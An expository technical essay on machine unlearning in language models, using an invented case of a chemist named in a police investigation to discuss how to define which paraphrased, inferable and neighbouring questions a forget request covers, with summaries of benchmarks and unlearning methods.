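# Which neighbouring questions a language model should still answer after it has been made to forget a topic

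## What a request to forget asks for

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer holds or gives out specific information. Developers use it when a person wants private details removed, when a publisher objects to copied text, or when a model holds dangerous knowledge. Retraining a large model from scratch without the material costs too much to do for every request. Whoever makes the request identifies something to forget, but rarely specifies which neighbouring questions the model should still answer.

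An invented case shows the difficulty. In 2011 a toxic agent escaped from a laboratory at Harlow Bay. The police investigated Elena Varga, a chemist there, and cleared her. Years later a language model still gives out the fact of the investigation to anyone who asks, and she wants that to stop. Here are eight questions a user might put to the model:

- **Q1.** Did the police investigate Varga over the release?
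- **Q2.** Which chemist did the police question after it?
- **Q3.** Who worked the night shift that day? (The model also knows that the police investigated the whole night shift.)
- **Q4.** Where did Varga study?
- **Q5.** What happened at Harlow Bay in 2011?
- **Q6.** How do doctors treat exposure to the agent?
- **Q7.** How does one make the agent?
- **Q8.** Which orchestra does the violinist Elena Varga, a namesake, play in?

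Her request plainly covers Q1, and it would be strange to extend it to Q8. Q3 is harder to decide because it mentions neither her nor the police, yet a truthful answer, combined with another fact the model has learned, would reveal everything she asked to have forgotten.

### The two sets and the training objective

Engineers usually begin with two collections of examples. The forget set illustrates what should go: for Varga it might hold Q1 in a dozen wordings, each paired with a refusal. The retain set illustrates what should stay, such as questions about other chemists and other accidents. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, give the common form of the training objective:

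$$\min_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_f)\in D_f}\big[\ell(y_f \mid x;\theta)\big] \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y)\in D_r}\big[\ell(y \mid x;\theta)\big]$$

$\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. $D_f$ is the forget set and $D_r$ the retain set. Each example has an input $x$, here a question. In the retain set, $x$ is paired with its ordinary answer $y$. In the forget set, it is paired with $y_f$, the response the engineers want instead, such as "I don't know". The loss $\ell$ is large when the model gives the wanted response a low probability, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over a set. The weight $\lambda$, which is zero or more, sets how much the retain set counts relative to the forget set. Liu and colleagues allow $\lambda = 0$ where no retain set exists, and then nothing in the formula protects Q4 or Q8.

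One variant, gradient ascent, drops the replacement response $y_f$ and only raises the loss on the original answer, so it doesn't specify what the model will produce instead. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey by Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), adds an optional third term that penalises large changes from the starting parameters. None of these versions has a term for questions outside both sets, and Q3 is very likely one of those questions. How the model responds to Q3 after unlearning depends on how the training generalises.

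Forgetting does not necessarily spread from the facts a request names to other facts about the same target. *Confess What You Know* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a model that had learned facts about invented authors. For each of 20 authors, the forget request named five facts the model had learned and left out five others. After 60 steps of gradient ascent on the named facts, the probability of the correct answer had dropped from 0.995 to 0.31 on those facts and from 0.996 to 0.62 on the omitted ones. It had also dropped to 0.66 for authors whom no request mentioned, so the omitted facts were affected little more than they would have been by the general damage to the model.

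Asking for too much also did harm. When Kim and colleagues expanded the request with five facts per author that the model had never learned, the figure for the unmentioned authors fell to 0.41, with hardly any gain on the facts that mattered. Gradient ascent is a blunt method and these authors are fictitious, so the exact numbers may not hold for real people and better algorithms. Still, Varga cannot see what the model has memorised about her, so any list she writes will probably omit some of it and include things the model never memorised.

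The choice of examples can matter as much as the choice of algorithm. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) tried to make a small Llama model forget 25 facts about the Challenger space shuttle disaster. One of their algorithms was negative preference optimisation, which treats the answers to be forgotten as examples of bad output. When they used it with an older collection of training examples, the model still revealed 96% of the facts under at least one form of question. With their own collection, which also asked each question in reverse, it revealed 12%. The new collection did not help RMU, a method that redirects the model's internal activations on forget examples, and the model still revealed 100% of the facts with either collection. They write, "The retain set thus defines the effective forget set". That seems right as a description of what training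 does, but it also means that whoever collects the examples decides how much the request to forget covers, usually without recording the decision.

### Scope and the two kinds of error

Writing it down calls for a rule that applies to every question, including those nobody thought to collect. Call this rule the scope of the request. It is a function $s$ that takes a question $q$ and returns one of three labels:

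$$s(q) \in \{\text{forget},\ \text{keep},\ \text{undecided}\}$$

The idea comes from model editing, which changes single facts in a model. The system in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (2022) stores each edit in a list and uses a separate classifier to estimate the probability that a new input falls within the scope of a stored edit. If the classifier places the input in scope, a second model answers in line with the edit; otherwise the original model answers. One can therefore run the classifier on Q3 to see whether it is in scope, but a model trained on the two-term objective has no separate classifier to run.

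*Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines unlearning formally. It argues that the forget set alone often fails to specify what should be removed, and it defines the scope of a text as all texts that represent the same unit of knowledge for the task at hand. This definition handles rewordings well but fits Q3 badly, because "same unit of knowledge" is a symmetric relation, while one fact can help reveal another without the reverse being true. The night-shift roster helps reveal that the police investigated Varga, but knowing about the investigation doesn't show who else was on the roster. These are different pieces of knowledge, so on the natural reading Q3 falls outside the scope and the model goes on answering it. A function that labels each question separately doesn't have this limit, though someone still has to supply the labels.

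The third label, "undecided", is for boundary cases, where reasonable people reading the same request disagree about whether it covers a question. The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) gives an example from hazardous knowledge. A question about Botox as a migraine treatment is ordinary medicine, but it also involves a toxin that a weapons-related forget request might cover. The model must still either answer such a question or not. The label only keeps the question out of the score until someone decides whether the model should answer it.

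With a scope in hand, two error rates follow. Take test questions that the model could answer before unlearning, since otherwise plain ignorance passes for forgetting. Then:

$$\text{under-forgetting} = \frac{\text{questions labelled "forget" that the model still answers}}{\text{all test questions labelled "forget"}}$$

$$\text{over-forgetting} = \frac{\text{questions labelled "keep" that the model no longer answers}}{\text{all test questions labelled "keep"}}$$

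Both rates depend on the labels as well as the model. Suppose a model refuses Q1 and Q2 and answers the other six questions. If the scope labels only Q1 and Q2 "forget", both rates are zero. Labelling Q3 "forget" as well raises the under-forgetting rate to one in three, although the model has not changed.

They also depend on which questions the tester asks. The Challenger model that leaked 96% of the facts leaked only 16% when Peleg and colleagues asked only direct questions, which name the disaster and ask for the detail. Reversed questions, which supply the detail and ask for the event, brought out 92%. The untouched model answered 51% of the retain questions correctly and the altered one 41%, so the model lost at least a fifth of the retain questions it used to get right.

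### Removal and suppression

So far "forget" has meant that the model stops answering. A person might instead want the information removed from the model entirely. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) argue in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that these two aims should be kept separate. Removal eliminates the influence of particular training data, most clearly by training a new model without them. Suppression makes certain outputs less likely, through further training or a filter around the model, but does not undo the influence the data have already had.

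Removal defines what to forget by which documents are deleted. The newspaper story that names Varga as a suspect has to be deleted, but it is less clear whether to delete the staff roster or an inquiry report that mentions her on one page out of two hundred. Bogen and colleagues raise the same problem with photographs. A request to delete someone's pictures might cover only those showing that person alone, or family photos too, or any in which the person stands in the background. The choice affects the eight questions indirectly. If the inquiry report is deleted, the model may lose its answer to Q5. If the roster stays, along with a line saying that the police investigated the whole night shift, the model may still work out the answer to Q1 from documents that never call Varga a suspect. The reference model, which is retrained without the deleted data to serve as a standard of comparison,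 also depends on which documents were chosen.

Suppression sets its boundary by what the model outputs. A filter can block any answer that ties Varga to the investigation and still allow an answer to Q5, even if the model learned both from the same report. This suits a request about one fact much better than removal does, but the information stays in the system. The system may even need to hold it twice because, as Bogen and colleagues point out about Spiderman, a filter has to recognise what it blocks. A filter for Varga needs some record linking her to the investigation, and enough about the violinist to let Q8 through. Suppression may serve Varga better than removal if she minds what strangers read about her, but it is no remedy if she objects to a company holding the record at all.

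The two-term objective is hard to classify as removal or suppression. Bogen and colleagues count such methods as suppression, even though they change the parameters, because the model did learn from the data and nothing guarantees that the data's effect has gone. Xu and colleagues use a separate term, parametric unlearning, for attempts to remove a target by changing parameters, and add that the change alone does not establish success. On either account, a model trained to refuse Q1 has become less likely to produce one answer but may still contain the fact.

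### A fact, a person or a capability

What the model should still answer also depends on the kind of thing the request names. Varga's own request names a fact, that the police investigated her. *Generative Model Unlearning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey covering text, images and sound, classes this kind of target as a relation between two things. The aim is to remove the relation but keep what the model knows about each thing, so it should still know about Varga the chemist and about the accident at Harlow Bay.

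She might instead ask the model to forget her entirely. The target is then an entity, under every name and description that identifies her, so the model should also forget where she studied. According to *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025), developers usually reduce such a request to a set of samples about the entity. Given what Kim and colleagues found, this shortcut is worrying because the model would retain most of the facts about her that the samples left out.

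A government worried about the agent would care about neither. It would want to remove a capability, helping someone make the agent, and Varga's name has no bearing on that. Capabilities are hard to trace to particular documents. Bogen and colleagues note that a high-school chemistry curriculum contains enough to derive the formulas of toxic molecules, and that removing all of it would be far too broad. The answer to Q7 may not appear in any single text that anyone could delete.

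In their survey, Feng and colleagues propose that a definition of any target should have three parts. The query scope covers the questions, and their variations, under which the target must stay hidden. The preservation scope covers what must survive, including some material close to the target. The presence criterion is a function that scores a question and its answer from 0 to 1 for how far the target is present. Each part can be defined badly, and they warn that a definition that is too narrow lets the target leak, while one that is too broad also deletes neighbouring material.

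Varga's case shows both failures. A criterion that looks for the sentence "the police investigated Elena Varga" is too narrow, because the answer to Q2 is just her name, which reveals something only when read with the question. A criterion that flags the name wherever it appears catches Q2, but it also blocks answers about where she studied and about the violinist. And if the preservation scope holds only general knowledge, such as capital cities and school arithmetic, the tests will show no damage even though Q4 and Q8 go unanswered.

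Real requests may not fit one type. Feng and colleagues say that privacy requests usually combine memorised texts, an identifiable person and private associations, each with its own query scope, criterion and preservation scope. Varga could want the model to stop reproducing the newspaper story word for word and to stop linking her to the investigation, but not mind it knowing where she studied.

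## Paraphrases of the forgotten fact

Suppose Varga asks only that the model stop revealing that the police investigated her. Few users will ask about this in the exact words of Q1. They might ask whether detectives ever looked into her, leave a blank where her name belongs, write in French, or describe her without knowing her name. If the model forgot only the wording of Q1, she would gain almost nothing.

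### When two questions call for the same fact

Two questions are equivalent if the same fact answers both. Let $F(q)$ be the fact that a question and its correct answer state together. Then:

$$q \sim q' \iff F(q) = F(q')$$

Two questions can have different answers but express the same fact once the answers are filled in. The answer to "How many seconds after liftoff did the Challenger break apart?" is "73 seconds", and the answer to "Which space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff?" is "Challenger".

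Evaluators have to decide beforehand how much counts as one fact. For SUITE, a collection of questions on the Challenger disaster and three other topics, Peleg and colleagues required each fact to contain only one thing a question could ask for. Under that rule, "the police investigated Varga and then cleared her" is two facts, and "Did the police clear Varga?" is not a paraphrase of Q1. One can still infer the answer to Q1 from it, since the police clear only people they have investigated.

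Rewording a question changes its vocabulary or word order but keeps the fact. Changing the verb can change the fact, however. "Was Varga a suspect?" is not quite equivalent to Q1, because the police can investigate a whole staff without suspecting anyone in particular. A fill-in-the-blank item turns the question into a statement with a gap, and the position of the gap determines what the model has to supply. Translation changes every word but keeps the fact, so by this definition a French version of Q1 is as close a paraphrase as an English one.

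A reversed question supplies the detail and asks for the target. This works well for the shuttle, because only one shuttle broke apart at 73 seconds. It works less well for Varga, because the full answer to "Whom did the police investigate over the release?" is the whole night shift, and she is only one member of it. A model could truthfully name her colleagues and leave her out, and a single label for the whole question cannot record that outcome.

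An indirect question, such as Q2 ("Which chemist did the police question after the release?"), describes the target instead of naming it. "Varga" is the right answer only if she is a chemist and the police questioned no other chemist. They investigated everyone on the night shift, so if a second chemist worked that night, Q2 has two right answers. "Questioned" also covers witnesses, whom the police may never have investigated. Q1 and Q2 are therefore equivalent only given some background facts about who is meant. If those facts were different, Q2 would be a different question with the same wording.

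SUITE's rules for writing questions address this by requiring that a description fit only the target. "The mission carrying seven crew members" fails because the shuttle Columbia also carried seven on its last flight, and adding the 73 seconds fixes it. A name alone may not be enough. "Who was the pilot of the Challenger?" could refer to any of the shuttle's missions, so the rules require "on its final flight". By the same standard, an evaluator should check the records for a second chemist before labelling Q2, and rewrite the question if there is one. Q2 then belongs in scope. The evaluator should also check whether the model can state Varga's profession. If it never could, it cannot identify her from Q2, and its failure to answer is not evidence that it has forgotten the investigation.

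### The ideal forget set

Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Domains to Instances*, apply equivalence to training text instead of questions. Let $D$ be the training corpus and $q_{\text{inst}}$ the statement to forget, for example "Ron is 16 years old". The real forget set contains only the verbatim copies of that statement in the corpus. The ideal forget set adds equivalents:

$$D_f^{\text{real}} = \{x \in D : x = q_{\text{inst}}\}$$

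$$D_f^{\text{ideal}} = D_f^{\text{real}} \cup \{x' \notin D : x' \sim x \text{ for some } x \in D_f^{\text{real}}\}$$

Engineers add paraphrases because a model trained on questions from a fixed template tends to suppress the template, and a synonym or a change of word order can bring the fact back.

Read literally, the formula leaves out paraphrases that already appear elsewhere in the corpus. The added statements must lie outside $D$, so these paraphrases belong to neither part. If a second newspaper reported Varga's investigation in its own words, its sentence would be left out. The authors can hardly have intended this, and dropping the condition $x' \notin D$ fixes it. But the omission matters for the retrained reference model, since they still regard retraining without the real forget set as the most feasible standard. A model retrained without the verbatim copies could learn the fact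 from the second newspaper.

A bigger problem is that Xu and colleagues use $\sim$ for logical entailments as well as paraphrases, although entailment runs in only one direction. In Varga's case, the target entails that the police investigated somebody at the laboratory, which is part of any decent answer to Q5. If the ideal forget set included entailments, the model would have to forget some of the public history of the accident. It seems better to reserve $\sim$ for statements of the same fact and to treat what follows from that fact separately.

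One method approximates the ideal set for single statements by having the model itself rephrase each one. Most of the rephrasings changed little more than synonyms, so they often stopped adding semantic variety within a single round. The set therefore takes little computation to build, but it probably contains few reversed or indirect versions, the forms in which forgetting most often fails.

### Why paraphrases are in scope, and how far

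A request to forget concerns information. Varga minds what strangers learn about her, and they learn the same thing from Q1 and from its French translation. Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) add in *The Erasure Illusion* that a language model generalises from its training text, so the text influences answers to prompts that never appeared in it. A model that forgets only the listed examples can still use what it learned from them.

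One can object that some requests are about particular records. Jia and colleagues distinguish data-level unlearning, after which the model should behave as if it had never seen certain records, from knowledge-level unlearning, which should remove everything the model could derive from them. They associate data-level unlearning with privacy and knowledge-level unlearning with copyright and safety, but they also say that complying with European privacy law often means erasing derived knowledge. Varga's request has the same aim. If only one newspaper story were deleted, the model could still answer Q1 from a blog post, and she would not consider her request fulfilled.

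The case for including paraphrases weakens as the wording loosens, because a looser question depends on more knowledge besides the target. One of SUITE's indirect questions is "After how many seconds into the flight did the disaster of January 1986 occur?" A model can fail it by forgetting the 73 seconds or by forgetting the connection between the date and the shuttle. SUITE can count both as successful forgetting because its instructions include an event's date among the facts to forget. Varga's request is narrower and doesn't cover her profession. If the model stopped answering Q2 because it no longer knew that she was a chemist, a test would wrongly record a success.

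A useful test for paraphrase is whether the answer comes from the target itself. This works better than counting extra facts, since no set number of them makes a question stop being a paraphrase. In Q2, the background facts only identify who is meant, and the model still needs to know about the police investigation to give the name. Q3 can be answered from a staff roster alone, so it is not a paraphrase of Q1.

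### What SUITE tests

SUITE's four topics are the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's illness and Britney Spears's conservatorship. The last two come closest to Varga's request, because the model should forget sensitive details about a person but retain other information about them. For each topic, a language model extracted 25 facts, which a second model and human reviewers checked.

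Every fact has a direct, a reversed and an indirect question, and each of these has ten paraphrases and five fill-in-the-blank versions. One language model wrote the wordings for training and another wrote those for testing, so that the model under test could not pass by recognising a style. The indirect questions appear only in the test. Peleg and colleagues count a fact as forgotten only if no wording brings it out:

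$$\text{facts revealed} = \frac{\text{number of facts the model gives away under at least one wording}}{\text{number of facts}}$$

This measure is stricter than an under-forgetting rate that averages over questions. The figure also cannot fall as testers add wordings, so results from tests of different sizes are not comparable. The strictness seems justified because a curious user needs only one wording that works. In one experiment, a model had learned its training refusals almost perfectly, with a loss below one millionth, but still revealed 12 of the 25 facts under at least one test wording.

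The retain questions fall into 16 tiers, ordered from closest to the target to furthest. For the Challenger disaster, tier 0 covers other facts about the same shuttle, such as the year of its first flight, tier 1 covers the Columbia disaster, and tier 15 covers the International Space Station. Tiers 11 to 15 appear only in the test. Syntactic controls copy the form of a forget question but change the subject, such as "How many seconds after the starting gun did Usain Bolt finish the 100 metres?" Lexical controls reuse a word from the topic in an unrelated sense, such as a question about the depth of Challenger Deep, the deepest known point of the ocean floor. There are also general-knowledge questions.

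### Models trained on the simpler data

Peleg and colleagues made their simpler training data by cutting SUITE down to match the pattern of an older dataset, keeping only the direct forget questions and the retain questions from tiers 1 to 5. They ran six methods on the small Llama model with each version, with the Challenger disaster as the target. The methods were negative preference optimisation (NPO); RMU; gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set; PDU, which treats unlearning as a constrained optimisation problem; JensUn, which trains the model towards a short refusal; and JensUn++, their extension of JensUn. The table gives the percentage of facts revealed and, in one column, the accuracy on tier 0.

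| Method | Simpler data: direct | Simpler data: direct or indirect | Simpler data: reversed | Simpler data: tier 0 accuracy | Full SUITE: direct or indirect | Full SUITE: reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92 | 92 | 100 | 44 | 92 | 100 |
| Gradient difference | 0 | 12 | 8 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| JensUn | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NPO | 16 | 28 | 92 | 16 | 12 | 0 |
| PDU | 12 | 24 | 92 | 12 | 20 | 24 |
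| RMU | 4 | 80 | 100 | 0 | 68 | 96 |
| JensUn++ | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After unlearning with RMU, direct questions still drew out one fact in 25, so an evaluator who asked only those would have called the method a success. Indirect questions raised that to 20 facts, and reversed questions drew out all 25. *Beyond the Unlearning Mirage*, a post about a framework that generates such questions automatically, suggests a reason based on the model's activations: simple questions usually activate dominant pathways, which unlearning disrupts, while questions that need several steps use other pathways that often stay intact. Peleg and colleagues object that the framework relies on a knowledge graph built by a model to separate what should be forgotten from what should be kept, so facts meant to be forgotten can end up among the retain questions.

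The tier 0 column shows that the altered models also lost neighbouring facts. The original model answered 11 of the 25 test questions about the shuttle's other history, and no altered model answered more than four. The JensUn++ model forgot the disaster almost completely, but it also refused to give the year of the shuttle's first flight. This counts as over-forgetting under SUITE's scope, although nothing in the simpler training data indicated that the model should retain facts about the shuttle's earlier flights. Some methods also impaired answers to questions that resembled the forgotten ones only in form. Gradient difference, for example, cut accuracy on the syntactic controls from 36% to 6%.

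A single word could also trigger the forgetting. Peleg and colleagues tried ten harmless questions containing "Challenger", including one about the Dodge car and one about the letters in the word. The model unlearned with RMU answered all ten with gibberish. When the word was written with a lower-case "c", its answers were readable but often wrong. Six of the ten answers from the JensUn model contained "No", and two from the NPO model mentioned the Challenger disaster unprompted.

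RMU had apparently made the model fail when a question contained the shuttle's capitalised name, but had left the facts in place. That would explain its row in the table, because direct questions contain the name while indirect and reversed ones leave it out. For Varga, this would be close to the worst result. The model would reply with gibberish to Q4 and Q8, which contain her name, but would still correctly answer Q2, which does not.

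### When the training data marks the boundary

The full SUITE data adds reversed questions, retain questions from tier 0, and lexical and syntactic controls. With this data, the NPO model no longer revealed any fact under reversed questions. On tier 0, JensUn++ went from no correct answers to nine out of 25. Accuracy over all retain questions improved for every method except NPO, where it fell by one point.

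RMU was still the one method that forgot poorly. Its training now included reversed questions that omit the shuttle's name, yet the model still revealed 96% of the facts when asked such questions, so sensitivity to the name cannot be the whole explanation. Training at ten times the chosen learning rate still left 76% of the facts recoverable under some wording, and it cut accuracy on the retain questions from 51% to 19%.

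Contrast between examples seems to matter as well as coverage. During training, Peleg and colleagues paired each retain question with a forget question of the same form. The model saw the Challenger's 73 seconds alongside Bolt's sprint, for example, and could tell them apart only by subject. When they broke up these pairs, the share of facts revealed rose from 4% to 40% for gradient difference and from 36% to 72% for PDU. The evidence for the lexical questions is weaker. Peleg and colleagues call them essential, but JensUn++ scored 62% on the lexical test after training with them and 68% without. This is probably because, as they note, tier 0 already contains harmless uses of the word.

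They also translated the direct questions into French and Spanish and disguised them in eight other ways, none of which had appeared in the models' training. Adding all ten forms to the test raised the share of facts revealed by at most two percentage points when models forgot the four topics one after another, and by at most five when they forgot them together. The results pool the ten forms, so the effect of translation alone is unknown. French and Spanish also keep names such as "Challenger" unchanged, so they are a fairly easy test, and a language in another script would be harder.

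Success on paraphrases is evidence that a model has suppressed the facts, but only weak evidence that it has lost them. After JensUn++ was used to make a small Mistral model forget all four topics together, the model revealed nothing under any tested wording, including translations. Its accuracy on tier 0 fell from 39% to 23%. Peleg and colleagues then trained it further on the retain questions, which by design contain none of the forgotten facts, and 23% of those facts came back.

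Another approach is to leave the examples alone and change the optimisation. Asif and Amiri (2025), in *OFMU*, start from the observation that unlearning does most damage where forget and retain examples pull the parameters in entangled directions. Their method takes several steps to increase

$$\Phi(\theta) = L_f(\theta) - \beta \cos\!\big(\nabla L_f(\theta), \nabla L_r(\theta)\big)$$

and then a step that mainly reduces $L_r$. Here $L_f$ and $L_r$ are the losses on the forget and retain sets, and the cosine measures how far their gradients agree. Where they agree, raising one loss raises the other too, so the method steers away from such directions, with $\beta$ setting how strongly.

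Asif and Amiri removed a tenth of the data in TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors, from a seven-billion-parameter Llama model. The model's utility score was then 0.61, compared with 0.62 for a retrained model and zero after plain gradient ascent. These scores alone do not establish that the model forgot the facts however a question is worded, since TOFU's questions follow the fixed templates that Xu and colleagues warn about. Better optimisation may reduce the harm to Q4 when the model forgets Q1, but someone still has to decide that Q2 belongs with Q1.

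### Beyond questions with a checkable answer

A novel or a body of dangerous instructions can't be reduced to 25 facts, and Jia and colleagues looked for text that could serve as a paraphrase of such material, starting with fan fiction. They trained a Llama model on twelve fantasy novels and the fan fiction based on them, then used NPO to make it unlearn one novel. They measured forgetting with a common metric that uses a passage's least probable words to estimate whether the model was trained on it. Fan-fiction sentences appeared less forgotten the further they were from the novel in the model's internal representation.

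This result is weaker than it looks because the model had also trained on the fan fiction, which was not in the forget set. A metric that detects training text should therefore detect it.

Their main experiment avoids the problem by generating new sentences. They fine-tuned the original model on the forget set alone and kept fluent sentences that this training had made more probable but that lay far from the forget set in the internal representation. They compared 100 of these sentences with the forget set, using three models, two unlearning methods, seven metrics and three forget sets (the novel, toxic comments and material on biological weapons). In 77 of the 126 comparisons (61.1%), the average scores differed by more than half a standard deviation.

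The disagreement was much more common for the novel (38 of 42 comparisons) than for the weapons material (22 of 42) or the toxic comments (17 of 42). In nine of these 77 cases, the new sentences looked more thoroughly forgotten than the forget set, rather than less. Jia and colleagues selected sentences for their distance, so the overall rate of 61.1% is a stress-test result and does not estimate how often the metrics fail on ordinary paraphrases.

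The new sentences are also not paraphrases in the sense of $F(q) = F(q')$. Training on a novel can make a sentence more probable because the sentence shares the novel's style or vocabulary, even if it states nothing that the novel states. Including such sentences may be appropriate for copyright, since a publisher may object to imitation of style, but it is too broad for a single fact. Training on the newspaper story about Varga would probably make many sentences about the Harlow Bay laboratory more probable, so a scope based on that increase would include Q5 as well as Q1.

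## Facts from which the forgotten one can be inferred

A model can pass every paraphrase test for Q1 and still let a user infer from Q3 that the police investigated Varga, by combining the night-shift roster with the fact that the police investigated the whole shift.

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024) formally defined this problem in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* and tested it on invented families. Suppose a model must forget that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross, but it also knows that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross and that Xavier is Camila's husband. If the model forgets only the first fact, a user can extract the other two and deduce it from them.

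### Deductive closure and minimal removal

Wu and colleagues write each fact as two things joined by a relation, such as (Camila, child, Wyatt). Let $K$ be the set of facts the model holds and $R$ a set of rules for deriving facts from other facts. The family example uses this rule:

$$(X, \text{husband}, Z) \wedge (Y, \text{father}, Z) \rightarrow (X, \text{child}, Y)$$

If $X$'s husband is $Z$ and $Y$'s father is $Z$, then $X$'s child is $Y$. The deductive closure $\Omega(K, R)$ consists of $K$ and everything that follows from it by the rules in $R$, in any number of steps.

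Let $U$ be the facts that an unlearning method actually removes, whether or not anyone asked for them to go. The method deeply unlearns a target $k$ if the target no longer follows from what is left:

$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U,\, R)$$

If the method removes $k$ but the remaining facts still imply it, the unlearning is only superficial. A method could meet the condition by wiping the model clean, so Wu and colleagues also define a minimal deep unlearning set $U^*$, which contains nothing it could spare:

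$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U^*, R) \quad\text{and}\quad k \in \Omega(K \setminus U, R)\ \text{ for every } U \subsetneq U^*$$

If the model holds only the three family facts, there are two such sets. Both contain the target, one with the fact about Wyatt's father and the other with the fact about Camila's husband. Either premise can be removed, and the definition gives no reason to choose one over the other.

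Two scores measure how close a method comes. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the collection of all minimal sets for the target, and let $\hat U$ be the one that the method covers best:

$$\text{recall} = \max_{U^* \in \mathcal{M}} \frac{|U \cap U^*|}{|U^*|} \qquad\qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{|(K \setminus \hat U) \setminus U|}{|K \setminus \hat U|}$$

Recall is the share of a minimal set that the method removed, and accuracy is the share of all other facts that it kept. A method that removes only the target from the family has a recall of 0.5 and an accuracy of 1. If it removes the target and the fact about the husband, both scores are 1. If it removes all three facts, recall is still 1 but accuracy is 0, because it also removed the one fact it could have kept.

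Even at a recall of 0.8, the target can still be inferred from the remaining facts. If it couldn't be, the removed facts would include a complete minimal set and recall would be 1.

### The first test

Wu and colleagues built a dataset, EDU-RELAT, that contains 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people, along with 48 rules for deducing relationships. They had first considered real databases but found them too incomplete. One, for example, listed country A as a neighbour of country B but not B as a neighbour of A. They trained four models (GPT2-XL, Phi-1.5, Llama2-7b and Llama3-8b) on the invented facts and then tried to make each model forget 55 relationships, one at a time.

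Finding the minimal set that a method covers best can be computationally intractable, so the paper approximates it. Its algorithm lists every combination of facts that implies the target and picks one fact at random from each combination that doesn't already contain a picked fact. It then does the same for each fact it picked, because the model might be able to deduce that one too. Finally, it puts back any fact whose removal was unnecessary. Repeated runs found between 6 and 17 different minimal sets for more than half of the facts, so having a choice of sets, as in Camila's family, is normal.

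They tested gradient ascent, NPO and two methods that first overfit a copy of the model to the target. One of these, task vectors, subtracts the resulting change in parameters from the original model. The other, Who's Harry Potter, lowers the probability of words that the overfitted copy makes more likely. No method reached 0.8 on both recall and accuracy with any model. Once recall reached 0.8, the best average accuracy was 0.77, for gradient ascent on Llama2-7b, so forgetting one relationship also removed almost a quarter of the other facts. Removing only the target did very little damage to the rest. The models lost mainly other family relationships and retained biographical facts better.

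These are old models and blunt methods, and the threshold of 0.8 is lenient for the reason given above. The results also depend on the rules. Two of the ten rules printed for deducing that someone is a person's child would, read literally, count that person's son-in-law or daughter-in-law as their child. This may be a misprint, but if the test used these faulty rules, it would require a model to forget facts that don't imply the target.

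### Cutting the routes in larger models

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, moved from invented families to facts about Harry Potter characters that models had learned in ordinary training. A model may stop stating that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings but still retain the fact that both are children of Arthur and Molly.

The DUMIC method first searches the model for chains of facts that connect the two ends of the target fact. It follows names that appear in the model's answers and others that it decodes from the model's internal activations. A second language model discards chains that don't support the target. DUMIC then weights each fact by the model's confidence in it and removes the set with the lowest total weight that takes at least one link from every remaining chain. This is a standard problem known as minimum cut.

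For 100 targets, they compared removing the targets alone, the targets plus every supporting fact found, and the targets plus the minimum cut. The table gives some of the results. A chain's forgetting score is 1 if the model now gets any fact in the chain wrong. Otherwise, it is the proportional fall in confidence in the weakest link. "Nearby answers unchanged" covers facts within three steps of the target that do not support it.

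| Model and unlearning method | Facts removed | Forgetting score | Nearby answers unchanged | Reasoning test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, gradient ascent | Targets only | 0.799 | 0.885 | 0.894 |
| | All supporting facts | 0.963 | 0.707 | 0.874 |
| | Minimum cut | 0.926 | 0.745 | 0.886 |
| Gemma4-31B, gradient ascent | Targets only | 0.552 | 0.888 | 0.740 |
| | All supporting facts | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
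| | Minimum cut | 0.690 | 0.905 | 0.698 |
| Gemma4-31B, NPO with a retain set | Targets only | 0.387 | 0.926 | 0.778 |
| | All supporting facts | 0.999 | 0.196 | 0.662 |
| | Minimum cut | 0.583 | 0.844 | 0.744 |

Removing every supporting fact by gradient ascent destroyed the Gemma model. The minimum cut avoided this but left much of the supporting knowledge in place. On Qwen, training on the targets alone gave a score of 0.799, so the damage spread to many premises that nobody had listed. When Wang and colleagues repeated that experiment but trained only a small set of added parameters, the score was 0.109. Whether forgetting spreads to unlisted premises therefore depends heavily on the training method.

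The forgetting score has the same weakness as a recall of 0.8, because it averages over chains while a user needs only one intact chain to infer the forgotten fact. The Gemma targets had about 28 known chains each, so a single intact chain would lower a target's score by less than 0.04. These targets had the most chains, which makes them harder than typical requests. On Qwen, the average score under the minimum cut fell from 0.99 for 50 targets to 0.73 for 200.

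Other 2026 tests have asked questions that take several steps to answer. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, sorted such questions by their logical form. Some require chaining two facts, some ruling out every alternative but one, and some working backwards from a false consequence. Relative to the model before unlearning, the accuracy of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model unlearned with NPO fell by 72% on direct questions and 61% on simple chains, but by only 31% on questions solved by elimination and 27% on those solved by working backwards.

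The hardest form of question varied by method. PALU, which intervenes on the first words of an answer, reduced a Qwen model's accuracy by about 80% on direct questions and on elimination, but accuracy on backward reasoning rose slightly. A test that uses only direct questions and simple chains, as most earlier benchmarks did, could easily pass a model that still reveals the forgotten fact when questioned in other ways.

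Unlike Camila's case, many of these questions ask about something that follows from the forgotten fact. Qian and colleagues ask on which continent Louis Joseph held citizenship, when the model was supposed to forget that he was a citizen of France. A correct answer suggests that the model still uses the forgotten fact, which is useful evidence about removal. But knowing that the continent is Europe isn't enough to infer that the country is France, so deep unlearning doesn't require the model to forget the continent. A scope that covered every consequence of the target would be much wider than one that covered its premises.

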